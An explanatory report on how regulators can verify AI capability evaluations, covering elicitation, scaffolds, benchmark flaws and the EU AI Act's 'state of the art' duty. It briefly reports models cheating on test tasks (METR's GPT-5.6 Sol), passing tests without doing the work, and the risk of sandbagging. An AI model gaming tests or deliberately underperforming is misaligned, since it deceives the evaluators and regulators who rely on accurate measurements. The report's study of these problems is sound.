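# Verifying AI capability evaluations: how regulators can establish the state of the art

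## What a capability evaluation is and what it takes to verify one

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as answering questions about virology or repairing faulty software, scores the results and compares the score with a reference point. A propensity evaluation, by contrast, measures how a model tends to behave in ordinary use. Developers run capability evaluations to decide whether a new model is safe to release, and governments increasingly rely on the results. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art.

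A regulator enforcing such a duty usually starts with two claims from the developer: that the model cannot do some dangerous thing, and that the testing behind this finding was as good as any. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, provides an example of the evidence. Reflection tested whether a pre-release version of its model Beam helped novices plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. Participants had five hours and no laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices, uplift being the extra ability a person gains from using the model. It also disclosed that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that the result was not statistically significant, so a regulator who read only the conclusion would not know how weak the evidence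 for it is.

### The parts of an evaluation

Several frameworks break evaluations into components. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, separate the system under test and its operating conditions from the task, the inputs, the grading criteria, the metric and the baseline. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cover much of the same ground in a checklist of what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. For verification, seven parts matter most:

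- the exact model version
- the task set
- the elicitation, meaning the work of getting a model to show its full ability
- the scaffold, meaning the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts
- the number of attempts
- the scoring rule
- the comparison group

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 67% on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 problems in which a model fixes bugs in real software. Changing any one of the seven parts of the evaluation can change that score or what it means.

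Verification starts with the model version, because the tested model may differ from the one customers receive. Safeguards can make a model refuse tasks it could otherwise complete, so a score obtained with safeguards on may understate what someone could do after bypassing them. The way evaluators access a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that the scores of openly available models varied with the company hosting them. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the host, and three different settings produced the same performance.

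As for the task set, Epoch AI notes that infrastructure difficulties led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 320 of those 477 would score 67.1%. On the full set, its score could be anywhere from 64.0% to 68.6%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

Elicitation and scaffolds can move the score much further. On this same benchmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported 33% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Epoch AI estimates that switching the scaffold alone changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The most careful measurement comes from a different benchmark, GAIA, which sets general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models with three scaffolds each on the same questions,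 and found a gap of 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure excludes attempts hit by a software defect, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The baseline scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so not all of the gap comes from how the scaffolds organise the work. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data did not support this. GPT-5.5 showed a gap of only 6 points on the same tasks, so giving every model the same scaffold does not make the comparison equal.

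Elicitation can also inflate a score. An evaluator who adjusts prompts on the same problems that produce the final result may be measuring how well the prompts fit those problems. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends reserving 20–30% of the problems for the final run and not looking at them beforehand.

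The number of attempts and the scoring rule are easy to overlook in a headline figure. If a model gets several tries at each problem and any success counts, its score will generally be higher than its average over the same tries. SWE-bench Verified scores a repair by running software tests on it, and models sometimes find ways to pass such tests without doing the work. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found this problem on its own tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR marked cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's capabilities, according to The Decoder.

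What anyone can conclude from the 67% depends on the comparison group. A score that beats last year's model may still fall well short of a professional engineer's. In the Beam trial, every participant worked with one of two AI models, so there was no group without AI. The trial can suggest whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, but it cannot directly measure either model's "uplift", which normally means how much a model adds to what a novice could do with a search engine.

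### Four steps of verification

An outsider can take up to four steps toward confirming the 67%, each requiring more from the developer or the checker than the one before.

A result may be *only reported*, meaning that the reader has only the developer's account of it. A detailed account helps an expert know where to look for problems, but McCaslin and colleagues point out that their checklist addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the underlying test.

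A result is *checkable from records* when an outsider can inspect what happened during the test. The International Network's guide advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of any automated grader's decisions, along with the model version, host, code version and all settings. A checker can use these records to recalculate the score, spot refusals counted as inability, and look for cheating. But the records come from the developer, and if it ran the test five times and kept the logs of only one run, those logs may still look in order.

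A result is *re-runnable* when an outsider has the tasks, the code and enough access to the model to repeat the test. Epoch AI re-ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found no statistically significant difference between its own scores and those developers had reported for the top models it examined. This is some evidence that developers reported those scores honestly, but it does not establish the exact scores. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

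Finally, a result is *reproduced* when someone else builds an independent test of the same capability and reaches the same conclusion. This guards against faults in the original tasks, which a re-run would repeat. The best-known fault is contamination, when a model's training data contains test questions or answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to offer developers a similar kind of independent test. According to Defense One (2026), its voluntary AI Technology Evaluation programme tests models on blind data, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tests covers dangerous capabilities, so for now the programme is more an example for regulators than a source of evidence.

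It seems natural for the strength of a claim to depend on who can check its evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Evidence that anyone can re-run would earn full support, and evidence open only to confidential reviewers would earn strong but qualified support. If researchers cannot show their evidence even in confidence, they could mention the result as context but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. One objection is that the most sensitive tests, such as those for biological weapons, are also the hardest to share, so the rule would discount evidence where the stakes are highest. The paper accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified and relies on confidential review to cover most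 of these cases. This works only if there are enough reviewers whom developers will trust with the material.

### A correct score and a valid test

All four steps can go well without answering the regulator's question. Checking that the score is correct establishes only that the model got 67% under the stated conditions. The regulator also needs to know whether the test is valid, that is, whether the 67% measures the ability that matters and whether that ability would show up outside the test.

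Biology offers the clearest example of the difference. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) then tested whether this kind of knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

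On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Both findings can be correct, because answering questions about laboratory work and doing the work are different abilities.

The laboratory trial does not show that the benchmarks were wrong about the risk. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data across tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a range from a modest reduction to a more than twofold gain. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's investigators adds that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the models, though doing so might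 have helped them troubleshoot, and that such trials may therefore understate what practised users could achieve. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and a regulator in late 2026 is dealing with far more capable ones.

Checking validity is slow and expensive. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The METR post suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks still track real ability. This is sensible when a company can tighten its safeguards after release, but it works much less well when anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because no one can recall the copies.

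### Who can see what

Regulators draw on three sources of evidence. Public benchmarks are tests whose tasks, or at least rules and scores, are open to anyone. In-house evaluations are tests that developers design and run on their own models. Third-party evaluations come from organisations outside the developer, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Rival developers and the public use the same sources but usually see less of the evidence.

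| Source of evidence | Regulators | Rivals | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Rules, scores and usually the tasks | The same | The same |
| In-house evaluations | The published summary, plus whatever the law or a voluntary agreement adds | The published summary | The published summary |
| Third-party evaluations | The published report, and in some cases the full one | The published report | The published report |

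Every row has exceptions. GAIA publishes the answers to some of its questions and withholds the rest to make cheating harder. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers omit details of their in-house tests from their public reports but share them with national AI safety institutes. A developer may also have reviewed a third-party report before it was published. METR disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

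Rivals see little more than the public does, but they have the staff and computing power to re-run a public benchmark within days, and a commercial reason to expose an inflated score. They have much less to gain from checking whether a competitor has understated a dangerous capability, and they rarely have the material to do it. Regulators therefore cannot count on rivals to check that kind of claim.

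### Two uses of "state of the art"

The phrase "state of the art" causes some confusion in this field because it has two meanings. The AI Act uses it for the best available evaluation methods when setting the evaluation duty. Other documents use it for the most capable models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, for example, explains that the institute concentrates on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general-purpose capabilities. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, likewise define "frontier" systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art.

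An evaluation can meet one standard but not the other. A company with the strongest model may test it with a weak scaffold and only a few questions, while a university team may apply excellent methods to a model two generations old. The best models are also easier to identify than the best methods. Models have public rankings, though imperfect ones, whereas NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

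Progress in models also changes what counts as a good method. When models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, a low score helped a developer rule out danger. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so the same test can no longer help rule out danger, even when it is run just as carefully.

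## What the law means by state-of-the-art evaluation

Article 55(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful or unintended behaviour. The aim is to identify and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks from highly capable models that could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. The non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces the text quoted here in *Article 55*, a page of its AI Act Explorer.

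The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, and that models released before the duty took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement is only months old, so the courts have had little chance to interpret the phrase. For now, its meaning has to come from the wording of the Act, the Code of Practice and older laws that use similar terms.

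### No official standard for testing models

Providers have no official test protocol to look up, despite the word "standardised", although the EU has a procedure for producing one. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a "harmonised standard", reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities must show that it broke the law instead of the company having to show that it complied.

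Article 55 extends this benefit to providers of models with systemic risk, but the standards now in preparation are for high-risk AI systems. These are a separate category, defined mainly by what a system is used for (recruitment, for example) and not by how capable the underlying model is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards, from risk management to cybersecurity, and all ten concern high-risk systems.

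Even these standards are late. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing them, set up their joint AI committee in 2021. In October 2025 they adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They adopted one of the standards, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its compliance work, and not how to test what a model can do. A white paper by Galisai (2026) lists several reasons AI is hard to standardise, including the randomness of models' behaviour and the immaturity of evaluation practices.

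In Article 55, "standardised" more plausibly refers to a fixed, written protocol that a provider applies consistently than to an official standard. If it required an official standard, no provider could currently meet the duty. The article's second paragraph also uses a different term, "harmonised standard", where it means the official kind.

Article 8 of the Act, which the European Commission cites in its request to the standards bodies, requires high-risk systems to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 55 leaves out "generally acknowledged". The omission may be a drafting accident, but it suggests that the provider of a very advanced model cannot defend an outdated test by arguing that a better one is not yet generally acknowledged.

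### What the Code of Practice requires

Without a standard, the most detailed account of the duty is the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for each systemic risk they identify (Measure 3.2). These risks always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

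The measure gives unranked examples of methods, including question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (testing by simulated attackers) and human uplift studies such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Signatories must choose methods that suit the model and the risk, and add some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Providers may therefore still use a multiple-choice biology test, but they would have trouble explaining why it suits a model that already outscores experts on such tests.

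The full requirements apply to the risk assessment that a provider must complete before release, and again when certain changes occur. During development, signatories can run lighter tests that do not meet them. They can also do less for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe" to an earlier one. Under the chapter's first recital, they can use a less advanced method where it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This last exception is sensible for a weak model that fails easy tasks even when testers work hard to help it. It is much less useful to the developer of a leading model, whose low score might reflect poor testing.

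Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. The glossary's suggested ways of showing it include using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance and power, keeping test data out of training, re-running the test under different conditions and inspecting the model's outputs in detail. A checker with good records could go through each item on this list, and Reflection's Beam trial would do badly on it.

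External validity means that the result can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. The suggested proof is weaker here. A provider may document the test environment, how it differs from real conditions, and how diverse it is. But a list of differences does not show whether they matter, and finding out can take a trial as large as the one by Hong and colleagues. The Code does not require such trials, so a provider could arguably satisfy the wording with a frank description of a test that predicts very little.

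Reproducibility is the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, so that others can check them. A provider may show it through peer review, reproduction by an independent third party, or the use of public interfaces, technical standards and tools. The provider may also securely release enough of its data, code, methods and elicitation techniques to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code's glossary lists these as examples joined by "and/or", so secure release to the AI Office can be enough on its own, without publication.

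Publishing a test of weapons knowledge could help the people the test is meant to guard against, and later models might train on the answers. But if it stays unpublished, a single public body may be the only outsider able to re-run it. A re-run, unlike an independent test, would not reveal faults in the tasks.

Elicitation, which can change a score so much, has an appendix to itself. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise two risks. Testers might get less out of the model than it can do, or the model might deceive them, for example by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The appendix mentions adjusting computing time, scaffolds and tools, as well as prompt engineering and fine-tuning (further training). It also sets two minimums:

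- The testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the provider's risk scenario.
- The test must match the way the provider expects people to use the model, for instance with equivalent scaffolds and tools.

These minimums are easier to apply than the phrase "state of the art" because they compare the test with something outside the field of evaluation. If customers run a model with a powerful public scaffold and the provider tested it with a basic one, an outsider who knows the test set-up can identify the gap. The comparison with misusers is harder to apply because the provider writes the risk scenario. A provider that describes a lone novice needs much less elicitation than one that describes a well-funded team of engineers, so anyone judging the elicitation has to judge the scenario first.

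### How the glossary defines the standard

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A provider that does only what its competitors consider best therefore does not meet Measure 3.2.

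"Appropriate", which appears throughout the chapter, means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether the method is best practice, state of the art or more innovative. Where the Code requires only "appropriate" measures, as it does for monitoring a model after release, best practice may be enough, although according to the first recital it often will not be. Evaluations must be both appropriate and state of the art. A state-of-the-art test of hacking ability, for example, would not be appropriate for assessing biological weapons risk.

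The standard also changes over time. The Code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as an example of grounds for updating the Model Report, the safety report that signatories send to the AI Office. A provider may therefore have to reassess a model that has not changed. EU data protection law similarly requires companies to consider the state of the art both when they design their data processing and while they carry it out.

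The group whose acceptance defines best practice is very small. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5–15 providers would carry the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement, which the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the chapter. In most industries, a newcomer can learn what the trade considers good practice from textbooks, training courses and former employees of other firms. That is far harder when there are so few companies and they keep much of their testing secret for commercial reasons.

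### The circularity argument

These definitions are open to the objection that the companies subject to the standard also control it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over, that partly follow providers' own criteria and that are hard to compare. Applied to the Code's glossary, the argument runs as follows:

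1. Best practice is whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as best.
2. The state of the art lies beyond best practice, so nobody can locate it without knowing where best practice ends.
3. Providers keep much of their accepted practice, and much of the more advanced work, unpublished.
4. Neither a rival nor any other outsider can therefore locate the standard, and a provider can claim to have met it without much fear of contradiction.

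The first premise follows directly from the glossary. The third is hard to measure, but the gaps in developers' public reports on biological and chemical tests support it.

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. If every provider agreed that one multiple-choice test was enough, best practice would fall, but the forefront of research would not, because it does not depend on what providers accept. The standard is therefore not strictly circular, although providers still have considerable influence over it because much of the leading work happens inside their companies. The Code also encourages them to develop alternatives. Under its sixth recital, a more efficient method counts as an advance in the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate equal or better safety outcomes, but outsiders cannot check that demonstration when the method is secret.

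A defender of the Code could answer that outsiders do not need to identify the standard as long as the regulator can. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must be able to justify to the AI Office, on request, why they chose a particular "best practice, state-of-the-art, or other more innovative" method. By comparing several providers' justifications, officials might notice that four retrain their models before testing for dangerous biological knowledge and a fifth does not, and ask the fifth why. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

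Comparing files solves only part of the problem, because it shows what providers do, and even the best of their tests may still be weak. To find the forefront, the AI Office also needs experts who follow the research. When the Code came out in July 2025, its drafting chairs called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warned that nobody there had the job of scanning developments at the frontier.

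Confidentiality is another difficulty, because Article 55(3) protects the trade secrets in these files. Officials therefore cannot simply tell the fifth provider what the other four are doing, and that provider might learn only afterwards that its tests fell short of a standard it could not have known. The AI Office could reduce this unfairness by issuing general guidance that describes the expected methods without revealing whose they are. It could develop the guidance in the taskforce of signatories it already chairs, whose purpose is to make application of the Code more coherent.

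The other answer is that published research sets a minimum. The glossary refers to the forefront of "relevant research", not of providers' own research. If a published method is clearly better than the one a provider used, and suits the model and the risk, the provider was not at the forefront. For instance, a provider that ignored the International Network's advice to reserve problems for the final run would fall below the minimum, and a critic would not need access to anyone's secret methods to point this out.

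This reply is sound but limited. Published research can show that a provider fell short of the state of the art, but the absence of a better public method does not prove that the provider reached it. The minimum will also be lower where researchers withhold their methods for safety reasons, as they may in biology. A critic also needs to know what the provider did, which a published summary may not reveal.

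The circularity argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion. Outsiders can identify the minimum the standard requires and can sometimes show that a provider falls short of it, but they cannot confirm that a provider has met the standard. For now, only the AI Office is in a position to try.

### The three tiers of the Kalkar decision

German courts faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a nearby farm sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court doubted that parliament could leave so much undecided and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

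In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Constitutional Court distinguished three ways, or tiers, of tying a statutory safety duty to technical progress. Schmitz argues in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that the same tiers can be applied to EU law on IT security. English texts usually translate the middle tier, *Stand der Technik*, as "state of the art".

| Tier | What it covers | What an authority must establish | Closest wording in the Code |
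|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Methods that have proved themselves in practice and that most experts accept | The majority opinion among practitioners | "Best practice" |
| State of technology | The most effective methods available, even without general acceptance | Which advanced methods work, including where experts disagree | "Goes beyond best practice" |
| State of science and technology | The latest scientific knowledge, even if nobody can yet put it into practice | What the latest research has found | "The forefront of relevant research" |

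Each tier gives better protection than the one below it but is harder to apply. As the court explained, an authority that enforces accepted rules only has to find out what most practitioners think, but those rules lag behind new technology. The next tier, the state of technology, avoids this lag, but the relevant facts are harder to establish.

The Code's "state of the art" most resembles the middle tier. It is above accepted practice, and the glossary allows for still more innovative methods. The reference to the forefront of research suggests the top tier, but requiring methods nobody can yet carry out would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. The chapter names elicitation techniques that evaluators already use, and its third recital calls for effort in proportion to the risk.

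However, the "standardised" requirement in Article 55 of the Act could weaken its "state of the art" requirement. Schmitz notes that German law presumes, unless someone proves otherwise, that technical standards reflect the generally accepted rules, the lowest tier. A future European standard for model evaluation might likewise record what experts already agree on. Providers who followed it would have the presumption of conformity even if research had moved on.

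According to Schmitz, the middle tier covers methods that are available on the market, and a proprietary tool that a single vendor offers to competitors only on abusive terms may not count as available. By the same reasoning, a technique that one AI developer keeps to itself would not be part of the standard for others. This would remove much of the unfairness of judging a provider by methods it could not have known about. But the Code's definition does not mention availability, so the AI Office would have to read this limit into it. The limit also should not excuse a developer from using its own best technique, because Appendix 3.2 requires developers to minimise the risk of under-elicitation.

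According to the Constitutional Court, when parliament uses an open standard, it leaves the authorities and, in a dispute, the courts to determine what the standard means. The judges defended this arrangement, arguing that rigid rules would hold back both technical development and safety. This reasoning applies even more strongly to AI, where a list of tests written into the Act in 2024 would already be out of date.

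German practice in IT security also shows how to make these judgements more transparent. BSI, the country's cybersecurity authority, accepts that no general definition of the state of the art is possible and identifies it using existing standards and examples that have worked in practice. The industry association TeleTrusT rates individual security measures with a standardised method, publishes the completed ratings and opens its guidance to public discussion, as its *State of the art* describes. A similar register of evaluation methods would give outsiders a much better idea of which methods count as state of the art.

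Schmitz observes that when industry associations set security standards, the criteria may not be transparent, and the associations have an interest in winning approval for what they already consider best practice. This concern is similar to the circularity objection, and it arose in a field with far more companies and more published knowledge than AI evaluation has.

### How much weight the Code carries

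The Code is voluntary. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. But only harmonised standards give providers a presumption of conformity. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In principle, the AI Office could therefore find that a signatory followed every measure and still breached the Act. That finding would be awkward to defend after the Commission had endorsed the Code, and a dispute is more likely to be about whether the signatory followed the measures properly.

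In such a dispute, much would depend on how the AI Office interprets the text. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives an idea of how it might do so. The paper interprets a different commitment, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk, as lawyers interpret legislation, by the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose. The Safety and Security chapter itself calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the AI Office read Measure 3.2 this way, a provider would find it difficult to defend a weak test on the ground that its competitors used it too.

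As of September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter matters only to the few signatories whose models fall into the systemic-risk category. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta, Reflection and Moonshot (the developer of Kimi K3) are not on the list.

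A provider that does not sign the Code still has the duty. If a provider of a model with systemic risk neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a harmonised standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55 does not specify what these means are. The provider would at least have to explain its protocols and why they reflect the state of the art, and an obvious way to do this would be to compare them with the Code's requirements. It could also argue for a different meaning of "state of the art", because the Act does not define the phrase and the Code's glossary defines it only for the Code. If the disagreement reached the EU's Court of Justice, the judges would interpret the Act itself and could depart from the glossary.

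## Public benchmarks and ranking models with them

Outsiders can check public benchmarks more thoroughly than any other evidence about an AI model, including a company's unpublished tests. The AI Act relies partly on benchmarks to decide which models have systemic risk, and the Code of Practice lets providers use them to show that a new model needs less testing than usual. Both uses depend on scores being accurate and comparable between models, which they often are not.

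### What an outsider can check

When a benchmark is fully public, anyone can inspect the answer key and re-run the test on any model on sale. Benchmark maintainers sometimes do this for a whole generation of models. The SWE-bench team ran current models with its own scaffold in February 2026. Willison (2026) welcomed the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because they did not come from the models' developers.

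Outsiders cannot see what happened before the test, such as what data the developer trained on, how many versions it tried and which scores it discarded. Re-running the test would not reveal any of this and would repeat an inflated score.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows that even a carefully built benchmark can fail. OpenAI created it in 2024 to fix problems in the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

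One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the tests required a detail that the task description did not mention. In one problem, the tests look for a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

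Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI examined only problems that were hard for o3, so the full number may be higher. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

If none of the 82 problems can be solved fairly, the highest honest score is about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. The benchmark was therefore close to saturation, which is when the best models all score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Someone who saw only the 80.9% would have assumed there was still plenty of room for improvement.

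The other reason was contamination. The problems come from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI had its GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem, for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original human repair or specific wording from the task for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case from only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced a parameter the tests required.

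This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training, but it does not show how much that raised their scores. An outsider could repeat the experiment with only the public tasks and ordinary access to the models. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because a model that cannot recite an answer may still have learned from it.

The tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, so METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on their ability. Still, a 60% score does not mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real software issues. Overly strict tests lower the score and lenient ones raise it, and nobody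 knows whether the two effects roughly cancel out.

### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter most when models are very good. A few errors make little difference when a model gets half the questions wrong, but they may account for most of the apparent mistakes of a model that gets nearly everything right.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, using problems and solutions supplied by specialists. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have failed several problems. The team went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions, which brought its final score to 49 out of 50.

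After the final runs, the team also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and it adjusted the grading to accept the variants it had seen. These corrections were reasonable, and the paper reports them openly, but they depended on someone taking the model's "wrong" answers seriously enough to ask the experts again. A developer has much more reason to do this when its own model loses marks than when a rival's does. Checking only the disagreements also misses any question where the model's answer and the answer key contain the same mistake.

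Errors in a benchmark's answer key are a particular problem for regulators when the developer wants to show that a model is not capable. Each correct answer marked wrong makes the model look safer than it is, and the developer has little incentive to investigate.

### One score, several set-ups

Even with a perfect answer key, two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because testers can run it differently. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, software environments and limits on tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for SWE-bench Verified, and models' scores rose significantly. Its main chart now leaves out the older results. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human-written fix, so that models cannot look it up. A tester who skipped these precautions could get a higher score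 from the same model.

Safeguards have made it harder to tell which model a score belongs to. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal unless they chose to send those prompts to Opus 4.8.

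Vals AI, a company that runs independent tests, therefore published two results for Fable 5 on GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions:

| How Vals AI treated refusals | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions | 93.18% | 2nd |
| Each refusal counted as a wrong answer | 55.56% | 94th |

The first figure combines results from two models, and the second measures the classifiers as much as the model, so neither measures Fable 5's knowledge. Both might still be useful to a customer, but they would be of little use to a regulator who wants to know what the model could do without its safeguards.

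FrontierCode, a newer coding benchmark, shows how much detail can lie behind a single percentage. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, designed it to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, which is the weakness METR identified in SWE-bench Verified. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page describes how the scoring works in that version:

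- The agent attempts each task five times, and the score is the average.
- Graders combine hidden tests with a checklist written by the project's maintainers, and failing any essential item gives a zero.
- Models run in different scaffolds, and Epoch AI's chart uses each model's best reasoning-effort setting.
- Cognition reports a checklist score and a separate pass rate, on either the 100 hardest tasks or all 150.

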